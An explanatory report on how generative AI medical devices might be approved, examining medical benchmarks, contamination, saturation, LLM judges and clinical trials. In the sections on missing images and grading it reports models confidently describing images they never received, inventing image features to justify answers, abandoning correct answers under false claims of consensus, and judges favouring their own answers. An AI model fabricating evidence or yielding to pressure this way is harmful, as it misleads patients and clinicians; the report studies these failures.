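In January 2025, South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety published a guideline on the approval of generative AI medical devices, which it described as the first in the world. The guideline explains which generative products count as devices and how to prepare an application. Almost two years later, American manufacturers have only a discussion paper.

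Britain's regulator, the MHRA, is learning from individual products through the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox it set up in 2024. Companies and regulators in the programme work through a product's problems together before any decision on approval. One of the first projects, from Philips, used a language model to write the summary at the end of a radiology report. A sandbox can reveal practical difficulties that a general paper would miss, but it covers only a few products at a time, and taking part doesn't authorise a device.

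The World Health Organization published guidance on large multimodal models in January 2024, addressed mainly to governments, developers and health care providers. The WHO has no power to approve devices, but it advised governments to assign an agency to assess and approve both the models and the applications intended for health care. It also recommended independent audits after large-scale release, with published results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability.

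The FDA's focus on the finished device is the better basis for approval, because a model's safety depends largely on what a company builds around it. But when several manufacturers use the same model, each may have to discover the same fault separately. They could all learn of it from a shared assessment of the model, which the WHO's advice would allow, but that assessment should not be taken as proof that any particular device is safe.

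## What do medical benchmarks of multimodal models measure, and what do they find?

The FDA's discussion paper describes benchmarks for a finished device with one intended use. Most existing medical benchmarks test the underlying model, because researchers and AI companies built them to compare models.

### How a benchmark is built

The builder of a benchmark first collects items, which may be exam questions, X-rays with a question attached or whole conversations with a patient. Each item needs either a correct answer or, if several answers could be good, a rubric in which doctors list points that a reply should or shouldn't contain. A scoring rule turns the model's results into one number, and many builders also have doctors answer the items so that their results can be compared with the model's.

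Each of these choices affects the score. In a multiple-choice test, a model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest among *m* options scores on average

$$S = k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

A model that knows 60% of the answers therefore scores 68% with five options and 80% on yes-or-no questions.

Two teams can report different scores for the same model on a multiple-choice benchmark if they use different marking software. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, found that their software marked some correct answers wrong because they were not in the required format. GPT-5.1, for example, sometimes wrote a paragraph when asked for a short answer. The team rewrote the software to accept the letter of the answer, its text or both.

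### Exam questions and image questions

MedQA is the best-known exam benchmark. Its usual English test set has 1,273 text-only multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and the score is the percentage answered correctly. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Darwin, a model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence, became the first to score 100%.

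High exam scores don't show that a company has the best tool for doctors. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes a *Nature Medicine* study that compared two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with the general models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on several benchmarks, though the study probably tested an OpenEvidence model older than Darwin.

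Image benchmarks attach one or more pictures to each question. The multimodal part of MedXpertQA, published in 2025, has 2,000 questions with five options each. About 60% ask for a diagnosis, and the rest cover treatment and basic science. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) reported scores of 77.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 65.5% for GPT-5.1 on these questions. Newer models have since succeeded both. An older benchmark, VQA-RAD, pairs single radiology images with simpler questions, such as whether a finding is present. The version used in *Mirage* has 430 yes-or-no questions.

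### Conversations graded by rubric

OpenAI built HealthBench in 2025 to test how models reply to people with health questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped write 5,000 conversations covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. A language model, GPT-4.1, grades each reply against the doctors' criteria, about 48,000 in total. For a message about chest pain, a reply might gain ten points for advising the person to call an ambulance and three for asking when the pain began, and lose eight for suggesting an antacid.

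OpenAI reported 2025 scores of 59.8% for its o3 model and 32.0% for GPT-4o. On a harder subset, o3 scored 31.6% and GPT-4o scored zero. By June 2026, the best score on that subset listed by LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmark results, was 33.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference between 31.6% and 33.1 doesn't show how much models improved, because the newer score is adjusted for the length of replies, and the site does not record who ran the test or with what software.

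OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, from 2026, covers questions that doctors themselves ask. OpenAI chose its 525 cases from 15,079 candidates to include many that were difficult for its recent models, according to the abstract reproduced by Wizwand, another site that collects scores. In about a third of the cases, doctors were trying to make the model fail. For comparison, doctors in the relevant specialty wrote replies with unlimited time and web access. The best system in OpenAI's tests, a version of GPT-5.4 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, did better than the doctors.

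Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* lists that system, a clinical product built on GPT-5.4, at 59. GPT-5.4 alone scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8. OpenAI reported 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, but LLM Reference warns that Anthropic scores the benchmark differently, so the two companies' figures aren't comparable. The product's 11-point gain over GPT-5.4 alone supports the FDA's plan to test the finished device instead of only the model.

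The selection of cases probably made the test harder for OpenAI's models than for their rivals. But OpenAI has the advantage of knowing the test well, since it uses both versions of HealthBench to track its progress, as it explains in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*.

A rubric can also test whether a model follows the guidelines it recognises. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 medical guidelines and had a language model write a conversation around each one. GPT-5 recognised 79% of the recommendations when they appeared in a conversation, but followed 63% when it had to give the advice itself. DeepSeek-R1 recognised 90% and followed 50%. Newer models have since replaced both, so the size of the gap today is uncertain. Some of the gap may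 come from differences between countries' guidelines, since advice that follows an American guideline could fail an item based on a German one.

### Broad suites

A benchmark suite combines many tests so that one weak test matters less. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) sorts medical uses into five categories that clinicians checked, including decision support, note-writing and communication with patients. A hospital that wants help with notes can look at the results for that category instead of an exam score. Warner and colleagues object that MedHELM relies heavily on restricted datasets, which makes its results hard for outsiders to reproduce.

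Medmarks, a suite from the companies Sophont and Prime Intellect and the research community MedARC, combines 30 public benchmarks, and the team ran 61 models on it. Software can check the answers in 19 of the benchmarks, and language models grade the open-ended ones. Medmarks ranks models by win rate, which is roughly how often a model beats the others on the same benchmark. In the May 2026 results, Gemini 3 Pro came first on the tasks software can check, with a win rate of 0.66, but eighth of twelve models on the open-ended tasks, where GPT-5.2 led with 0.64. A model's win rate depends on which other models are tested, so it can rise when the team adds weaker ones.

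The benchmarks in the suite also vary widely in difficulty. On average, models scored 78% on MedQA but only about 24% on the text part of MedXpertQA, so a company could make the same model look excellent or poor by choosing which score to advertise. Medmarks mainly tests language, so its rankings don't show how well models read images.

### Testing the steps as well as the answer

MedBench, a benchmark from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, includes images. *MedBench v4* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of more than 700,000 tasks reviewed by clinicians from over 500 Chinese institutions. A language model scored the open-ended answers. GPT-5 had the highest multimodal score, 54.9 out of 100.

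Version 5 replaced it in June 2026, with 63 tasks covering text, images and agents that use tools. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MedBench v5*, reported these average scores, again out of 100:

| Model | Text tasks | Multimodal tasks | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro | 66.6 | 51.7 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | 50.7 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.4 | 50.1 | 95.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.2 | 48.0 | 96.7 |
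| Grok 4.20 Beta | 66.9 | 35.1 | 94.6 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 43.9 | 28.1 | 72.9 |

The tasks changed, so the drop from 54.9 to 51.7 doesn't mean that models got worse. Comparing columns is risky for the same reason. The multimodal tasks separate the leading models much better than the text and agent tasks do, but the resulting ranking is uncertain because the automatic scores agreed only weakly with human ratings of 440 answers (a rank correlation of 0.26).

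The new version also examines how a model reaches its diagnosis. The team withheld test results in some cases, added a contradictory fact in others, and supplied evidence late in others. They checked whether the model noticed what was missing, asked useful questions, spotted contradictions, updated its diagnosis and based its conclusion on the evidence it received. This is closer to a doctor's work than answering a question that contains every relevant fact.

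GPT-5.5 detected 29% of contradictions in multimodal cases where evidence was both missing and late, but all of them when the researchers also inserted a deliberate contradiction. The researchers suggest that an obvious contradiction makes a model more alert. But there were only 15 multimodal cases, so the difference could be mostly chance.

### What happens when the picture is missing

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran six experiments to test whether a high score on an image benchmark means that a model can interpret images. They used questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question pairs a short description of a patient with one or more images.

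In the first test, models answered the questions without the images. The second test repeated this with 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the picture. Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20%. The table gives the percentage correct with and without images.

| Model | All NEJM questions | All JAMA questions | Questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
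| GPT-5 | 80.9 → 67.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 66.3 → 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 → 65.0 | 84.8 → 74.9 | 67.4 → 37.1 |
| o3 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 61.7 → 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 → 66.5 | 80.5 → 78.4 | 58.9 → 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 → 37.3 | 69.9 → 68.9 | 46.3 → 3.4 |

Scores on the JAMA questions dropped only slightly without the images, so they mostly measure how well a model reads text. If the text describes the patient's symptoms and test results, a good doctor might not need the picture either, so the small drop isn't necessarily a fault in the models. The last column is more worrying, because four of the models scored well above chance on questions that should have been impossible.

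GPT-4o scored 3.4%, the lowest score in the table, because it often declined to answer. A doctor would want a tool to decline when it hasn't received the image, but the scoring rule gives no credit for declining, so it rewards models that guess.

The next two experiments tested whether models use clues in the answer options. Reordering the options lowered GPT-5's score without images from 37.7% to 32.0%, but raised its score with images from 66.3% to 70.9%. Of the five models, only o4-mini had a lower score with images after the reordering. This is weak evidence that models depend on the order, especially since five percentage points is only about nine questions.

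The researchers then replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. GPT-5's score with images rose to 90.9%, as expected, since irrelevant options are easy to rule out. Its score without images fell to 20%, the same as guessing among five options. The original options must therefore have been helping the model. They may have hinted at the answer, or the model may have recognised the question from its training data.

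In the fifth experiment, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and swapped each picture for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5 scored 83.3% with the original pictures and 51.7% with the new ones. They see this drop as a failure to interpret the pictures, though they acknowledge that the new ones may have been harder. But if GPT-5 had kept its old answers, it would have scored at most 17%, so it must have used the new pictures in many cases.

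Finally, the researchers asked models to reason step by step on about 100 questions. This lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini. Reading the explanations, the researchers found correct answers that the models had justified by describing features that were not in the image.

The word "illusion" in the title is therefore only partly justified. The models clearly used the images, since GPT-5's score on the questions that required them fell by almost 29 points when the images were removed. But the headline scores overstated how well the models could interpret images.

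### Later tests on newer models

Asadi and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Across six benchmarks, three of them medical, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images, on average.

This figure sounds worse than it is, because it includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no benchmark, a model that scores 70% with images would keep 71% of its accuracy by tossing a coin. A fairer measure subtracts the chance score *g* from the accuracy without images (*B*) and with images (*A*):

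$$\text{share kept} = \frac{B-g}{A-g}$$

On MedXpertQA, GPT-5.1 answered 877 of the 2,000 questions (43.9%) correctly without images. That is 67% of its accuracy with images, or 52% after subtracting chance from both scores. Gemini 3 Pro answered 758 correctly without images, and the corresponding figures are 49% and 31%. Gemini 3 Pro evidently got much more from the images, so its higher benchmark score is better evidence that it can use them.

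The team trained a small text-only language model on the public training questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 chest X-ray questions. On separate test questions, it outscored every leading multimodal model and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. It had learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions were written, an advantage the radiologists didn't have. A model can therefore outperform radiologists on an X-ray benchmark without seeing an X-ray, though the experiment doesn't prove that the leading models rely on the same patterns.

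Asadi and colleagues removed every MedXpertQA question that at least one of three models answered correctly without the image, which left 514 of the 2,000 questions. GPT-5.1's score fell from 65.5% on the full benchmark to 41.1% on the remaining questions, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 77.8% to 52.3%.

The cleaning removes too many questions. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions ($1 - 0.8^3$), so the cleaning would remove about half the benchmark even if the text contained no clues. It also keeps questions whose text suggests a wrong answer, which may explain why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the cleaned version of a microscopy benchmark, below the 20% expected from guessing. The new scores therefore don't measure the models' true visual ability, as the researchers warn.

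They also asked the models 200 questions about images they hadn't attached. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. When asked repeatedly to diagnose a missing skin photograph or heart recording, Gemini 3 Pro often named a serious disease, such as melanoma or a heart attack. Outside benchmarks, a patient whose photograph failed to upload could get a frightening diagnosis that isn't based on any image. A manufacturer can prevent this particular error with ordinary software that checks whether the image has arrived.

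Other studies suggest that models' use of images depends on the question. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) audited eight open-weight systems, which anyone can download, two of which were language models given only the text. In one set of questions, every finding was present in the image, so a model could do well by always agreeing that the finding was there. A text-only model beat the multimodal models on this set. On questions that needed the image, all the systems that used it beat the text-only model. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) likewise argues that accuracy on common benchmarks such as VQA-RAD overstates visual reasoning.

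*Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) tested whether a model gives up an answer more easily when it has no image to support it. The study used 60 Italian medical exam questions, with either the real image or a blank one. When falsely told that the consensus favored another answer, the model switched in 94.4% of cases with the real image and 98.1% with the blank one. Across the two kinds of pressure in the study, 99 of 100 changes made the answer worse. A doctor therefore can't find out whether the model used the scan by challenging its answer, and may lead it to abandon a correct one.

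### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the questions or answers of the benchmark that later tests it. Suppose a model can answer 70% of new questions, and it has memorised the answers to 20% of the benchmark. It scores

$$0.8 \times 70\% + 20\% = 76\%$$

although it would still get only 70% of new cases right. The developer may not know this has happened, because public benchmarks are on the web pages from which companies collect training text.

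Outsiders can rarely prove contamination, since they can't search the training data. Asadi and colleagues found that naming a benchmark raised models' accuracy. The name contains no medical information, so the models had probably learned something about the benchmark itself, though they could have memorised its questions or learned only its style.

A model can learn that style without seeing any test questions. Eight of the Medmarks benchmarks come with separate training questions, and Warner and colleagues encourage developers to use them to improve models' medical reasoning. Some of the resulting rise in scores may reflect better reasoning, but the experiment with ReXVQA shows how much scores can rise when a model learns only the style.

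Keeping the questions private reduces the problem. Version 4 of MedBench kept its correct answers on its own server and selected a new set of questions about every three months. But outsiders can't easily check private questions for errors or hidden clues. Independent doctors could inspect a sample under a confidentiality agreement.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. MedQA is saturated. If two models scored 97% and 98% on its 1,273 questions, the difference could easily be chance. The agent tasks in MedBench v5 are also close to saturation, with every leading general model scoring between 92 and 97.

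When a benchmark's answer key contains errors, a high-scoring model's score can rise even as its answers get worse. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong official answer. A model that is always medically right scores 98%. To reach 100%, it has to give the 20 wrong answers, which it might learn from contaminated training data or from questions with similar mistakes. This is a realistic concern because Warner and colleagues noticed that some newer models can correct poor reference answers.

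A perfect MedQA score is good evidence that a model can answer licensing-style questions, a skill that can still matter after models saturate the benchmark. But the exam starts after someone has examined the patient, collected the relevant facts and reduced the possible answers to a short list. Further gains on such a test can't show whether a model has become better at those steps.

### Are researchers testing current models?

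Clinical studies could fill some of these gaps, but they often test old models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, September 2026) surveyed work published between January 2023 and June 2026 on language models. A search of PubMed, a database of medical literature, found 11,628 records. Software classified each record by study type and searched its title and abstract for model names.

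The researchers classed only 296 records (2.5%) as trial-grade: 84 randomised trials, 4 other clinical trials and 208 observational studies. The percentage understates how much of the original research is rigorous, because the total includes reviews and commentaries. Even so, 84 randomised trials is very few for a field that published 2,346 records in the last three months.

The "gap" in the survey's title is the time between the release of the newest model a study names and the study's publication. The researchers could calculate it for 5,775 records. The average rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

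Some increase in the gap was inevitable, because a model that its developer has stopped updating gets three months older every quarter. The researchers estimated that the gap would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter if everyone had kept studying the same mix of models, but it grew by 0.329. Moving to newer models therefore offset about 56% of the expected growth ($1 - 0.329/0.753$).

Randomised trials tested the oldest models of any original research. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for preprints, which researchers post before peer review. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this gap to the choice of model rather than to slow research. In their analysis, 62% of randomised trials tested a model from a discontinued family, against 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind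 than other designs, although only 22 trials fell into that group.

The 62% may be too high, because the survey groups "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has discontinued. A trial of a newer model would apparently count as a study of GPT-3.5 if its abstract said only "ChatGPT". This could have happened often, since only half of the randomised trials that named a model specified the version. In that case the trials would be more current than the survey suggests, but readers still couldn't tell which model the results apply to.

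Bin Tareaf and colleagues recommend that trials report the exact model version and treat the model as a replaceable part. For example, a trial of an X-ray drafting tool could let the company install a newer model halfway through, then report the results for each version separately. The trial would have to be larger, because each version would need enough patients. But the results for the newer model would be more useful to a hospital than a precise estimate for a model it can no longer buy.

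## Can a benchmark result count as evidence for approval?

Regulators already accept something close to a benchmark. BoneView's maker ran its software on a fixed set of 8,918 stored radiographs and scored it by counting the fractures it found. The FDA's *Request for Public Comment* on measuring how AI-enabled devices perform in use notes that many devices are evaluated mainly through retrospective tests or static benchmarks. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA considers such tests useful as a baseline but not designed to predict how a device will behave as clinical conditions change.

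A score that a developer publishes for a general model is much weaker evidence than BoneView's test, even if the number is higher.

### A score of 92%

Suppose the company behind the imagined X-ray reporting tool runs the tool's underlying model on a public benchmark of 2,000 five-option questions about chest X-rays. The model gets 92% right (95% confidence interval about 91% to 93%). The company sends this result to the FDA as evidence that the tool can draft reports for radiologists to edit and sign.

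| What a regulator needs | What the company has | What it would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the intended use | Answers to multiple-choice questions | Test whole draft reports |
| The finished product | A test of the model alone | Test the tool with its hidden instructions, filters and screen |
| Unseen, representative data | Public questions that may be in the training data | Collect new X-rays from hospitals that supplied no development data |
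| Acceptance criteria fixed in advance | A score with no pass mark | Set a limit for each dangerous error before the test |
| Independent graders | Its own staff and marking software | Hire outside graders |
| Subgroup results | One average | Report results by age, sex and type of X-ray machine |
| Repeated runs | One answer per question | Run the tool several times on each image |

The most basic problem is that the benchmark task doesn't match the device's intended use. In its August 2026 discussion paper, quoted by Innolitics, the FDA repeats that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". A model that picks the right diagnosis from five options might still leave that diagnosis out of a report when nobody suggests it.

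The mix of cases can also make an average misleading. Suppose half the X-rays in a benchmark are normal, and the model is right on 99% of the normal ones and 85% of the abnormal ones. Its score is 92%. In a clinic where only 10% of X-rays are abnormal, the same model would be right 97.6% of the time, but it would still get 15% of the abnormal ones wrong.

According to Innolitics, the FDA lists contamination, saturation and poor representativeness as problems with public test sets. A manufacturer could fix some of these problems by writing its own test. To limit contamination, it could publish its methods and a few sample cases and keep the other cases private.

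The company would also have to set its pass marks before seeing any results, so that it couldn't score 92% and then choose 90% as the target. Hall Render notes that it would have to choose its expert graders by then as well.

### How many cases without a dangerous miss?

A reviewer needs a separate figure for errors that could kill a patient, because an overall score counts all errors equally. A model that scores 92% on 2,000 questions gets 160 wrong. Some of those errors might be harmless, such as the wrong name for an old rib fracture, but others might be missed collapsed lungs.

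If testers find no dangerous misses in about 300 independent cases, they can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. They need more cases if they want to allow for a few misses. To support the same claim with *k* misses, the number of cases *n* has to satisfy

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}(0.01)^i(0.99)^{n-i} \le 0.05$$

The left side is the probability of seeing *k* or fewer misses if the true miss rate is 1%. The table gives the smallest test for each value of *k* and the chance that two fairly safe tools would pass it.

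| Misses allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

A test on 299 cases is therefore small but hard to pass. Even a tool that makes half as many dangerous errors as the limit allows would fail it more than three times out of four. The manufacturer has to choose a row before the test starts. If it begins with 299 cases and adds more each time it finds a miss, it gives itself several chances to pass, and the 95% confidence no longer holds.

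The test also needs enough patients who have the condition. To claim that the tool misses fewer than 1% of collapsed lungs, the manufacturer needs about 300 patients with a collapsed lung, and several images of the same patient count as one case. If one X-ray in 200 shows a collapsed lung, the manufacturer has to search about 60,000 ordinary X-rays to find them. The public benchmark might contain 40 questions about collapsed lungs, and even if the model answered them all correctly, its true miss rate could be as high as 7%.

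The FDA has not proposed sample sizes for generative devices. Lenz expects sample size and statistical analysis to be the main challenge in confirming benchmark results clinically.

### Ten runs on the same image

A generative tool may write a different report each time. If a model is right 95% of the time and its errors fall at random, the chance that it is right in all of ten runs is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

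But errors may cluster on difficult images. Suppose a model is always right on 90% of images and right half the time on the other 10%. Its average is also 95%, but it is right in all ten runs on only about 90% of images. A model with the same average that makes the same mistakes every time would be right in all ten runs on 95% of them.

Inconsistent output can mislead a radiologist who reads only one draft per X-ray. If the draft for a patient's March X-ray mentions a small lung nodule and the June draft leaves it out, the radiologist may think the nodule has gone.

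Repeated runs also reveal errors that one run would probably miss. If a tool makes a dangerous mistake on a certain image in one run out of ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing it, and ten runs have a 35% chance of missing it. Testers would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The extra runs cost little, but radiologists have to grade the draft reports. Ten runs on each of 299 X-rays produce 2,990 drafts. At three minutes per draft, one radiologist would need about 150 hours, and most protocols would use at least two radiologists.

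### Can a language model do the grading?

An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, could do this grading overnight. The FDA doesn't rule this out in its discussion paper, writing that its expectations about independent graders "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Innolitics, a consultancy, interprets this as conditional acceptance and adds that a judge should be qualified in the clinical field and checked against a sample that people have graded. It suggests that doctors might grade 1,000 of 10,000 reports and use them to train a model to grade the rest. Innolitics builds such systems for manufacturers and has lobbied for them since 2024, so it has an interest in an optimistic reading.

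*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with doctors. Five language models each answered 3,800 fill-in-the-blank questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Ten physicians marked the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. All ten marked the answers to a core set of 200 questions, and two or three marked the answers to each of the others. Nine language models then graded the same answers.

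The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers compared each physician with the consensus of the other nine, and each judge with the consensus of all ten.

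| Grader | Kappa | Agreement with the physicians' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Average physician | 0.709 | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.694 | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.616 | 84.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.541 | 82.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.327 | 69.2% |

The best judge agreed with the consensus almost as often as a typical physician did. Most of the nine judges were small, cheap models running at their lowest reasoning settings, so the strongest current models might do better. Combining judges barely helped. The best panel of five had a kappa only 0.001 higher than Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though the researchers picked that panel because it did best on these same 200 questions.

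In the same study, four of the five models that graded their own answers gave them higher marks than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. That could easily reverse a ranking, since only 9 points separated the two best models in the physicians' marking. But the comparison doesn't show whether these models favoured their own answers in particular, because a judge that gives everyone high marks would also give itself high marks. Philipp and colleagues would have to subtract each judge's leniency towards other families' answers to tell the two apart. Either way, the finding supports the FDA's demand for independence. Judges also gave higher marks to other models from their own family in five of six comparisons, which suggests extending the demand to those models too.

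The other problem is that the AI judges are overconfident. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini gave a verdict on all 19,000 answers. A manufacturer that wants doctors to check the uncertain cases therefore can't rely on these models to identify them.

Flashcard answers are also much easier to grade than X-ray reports. The physicians had the official answer in front of them, most answers were presumably short, and there were no images. Even if a judge also agreed with doctors 88% of the time on X-ray reports, that would be far too low for counting rare errors. Suppose 30 of 3,000 reports contain a dangerous error, and the judge classifies 88% of both the dangerous and the safe reports correctly. It flags about 26 of the 30 dangerous reports, along with about 356 safe ones. The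 apparent error rate is almost 13%, when the true rate is 1%.

The judge could still save time as a filter. Doctors would check about 380 flagged reports instead of 3,000, but they would not see the four dangerous errors that the judge missed. Checking a random 300 of the unflagged reports would probably find none of these. A better test would be to have radiologists insert dangerous errors into 300 good reports and count how many the judge catches. If it catches them all, its miss rate for errors of that kind is probably below 1%.

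### From simulated cases to patients

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents to reach a diagnosis, took a test that resembles a doctor's work more than an exam does. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the preprint that introduced the test, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. In each one, a doctor or an AI system asks for more facts, requests tests and names a disease when ready. A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", holds the case file and reveals information in response.

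Microsoft published newer results for MAI-DxO in *Science* on October 22, 2026. The system identified 83% of the diagnoses, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials (Fox News, *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test*, 2026). Physicians without references identified 22% (박, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, 2026). On more typical cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

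This is strong evidence that the system can find a diagnosis when it has to ask for the facts. It is also better evidence than an exam score, because a system that stops asking too early will fail. But the comparison somewhat favors the AI. As IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out, specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases, and the study included neither. The choice of comparator also matters, since using references alone raised the physicians' scores by 14 points.

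The lead shrank from 47 points on the hard cases to 33 on the emergency ones, so a result for one mix of patients can't be assumed to hold for another. Journal cases are also puzzles with known solutions, and they can't show how often the system would pursue a rare disease in someone with an ordinary headache. Microsoft reports that the system reached its diagnoses with fewer tests than the doctors, at a third to half the estimated cost. That is reassuring, but it comes from the same simulation.

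The result also depends on which model MAI-DxO uses. In the 2025 preprint, the coordinating software raised the accuracy of existing models by an average of 11 percentage points. IT之家 reports that the later gains came largely from better underlying models, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performed best. A regulator would therefore need results for the exact combination of software and model on sale.

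EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. EconoTimes describes the study as planned, while 박 reports that it has begun. In the FDA's terms, a study with real patients could supply the clinical confirmation that the simulation lacks.

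*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can go wrong at that step. In this trial, 1,298 members of the public in Britain read medical scenarios and had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever sources they normally would.

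| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group. Some left out important symptoms, and others didn't act on a correct suggestion from the model. The models' own results also differed greatly between the two tasks, so a developer that published only the 94.9% would have hidden a serious weakness in advice about where to seek care.

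Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, but these did not predict the problems that real people had. A simulated patient who answers every question clearly makes a chatbot look safer than it is. This is relevant to the FDA, which, according to WSGR, is considering synthetic data and virtual patients for automated testing and asks how manufacturers should account for the differences from real data.

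All three models are now old, and current ones may be better at asking for missing details. A developer of a symptom chatbot should repeat the trial with its own product. The low figures don't apply to the X-ray tool, because a radiologist knows far more than the participants did and can look at the image. But in both cases a person decides how to act on the model's answer, and a benchmark doesn't test what that person does.

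### Should there be one shared test?

Each manufacturer can now choose its own test cases, which makes results hard to compare. A shared test would put every X-ray reporting tool through the same cases. Innolitics welcomes the idea because a "common exam" would give FDA reviewers scores they could compare across submissions. A shared test would also have solved the problem in the FDA's fictional 510(k) summary, where the new program and its predicate were tested on different patients.

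A shared test would also save a lot of work. If five companies each need 300 patients with a collapsed lung, all five have to search tens of thousands of X-rays. One organisation could do this once, get several radiologists to agree on the answers, and include enough patients from smaller groups to reveal a difference in accuracy between groups. Small companies would benefit most, since they have the least access to hospital archives.

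The FDA is asking whether qualified third parties could maintain the datasets and carry out parts of the assessment, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). WSGR adds that the datasets could be sequestered so that manufacturers would not see them. The FDA cites two existing programmes as possible models. In one, it qualifies a measurement tool that many manufacturers can then use. In the other, accredited laboratories test devices against recognised standards. Neither programme currently covers the competency of generative AI.

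The EU has a similar aim but gives less detail. Article 15 of the AI Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, but it sets no deadline and names no benchmark. A high benchmark score, unlike compliance with a harmonised standard, does not create a presumption that a device complies with the Act, so the manufacturer has to persuade its notified body that the test is relevant.

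The main objection to counting benchmark results as evidence is that companies would learn to pass the test instead of making safer products. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) compares the FDA's approach to the exams that doctors take. But unlike a doctor taking an exam, a company can enter many versions of its model.

Hiding the questions doesn't fully prevent this. Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 cases and a pass mark of 92%, and a company's tool has a true accuracy of 90%. The tool has about a 2% chance of passing by luck. If the company enters 20 slightly different versions that are equally accurate and make independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is about 30%. In practice the versions would share many errors, which lowers the chance. But if the company also receives its score each time, it can learn which changes help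 on this particular test and build on them.

Practice questions can also raise a model's score, as they did for Asadi and colleagues' text-only model, which beat radiologists without seeing an X-ray. If a regulator released practice cases in the same style as its hidden ones, developers could likewise exploit patterns shared by both sets.

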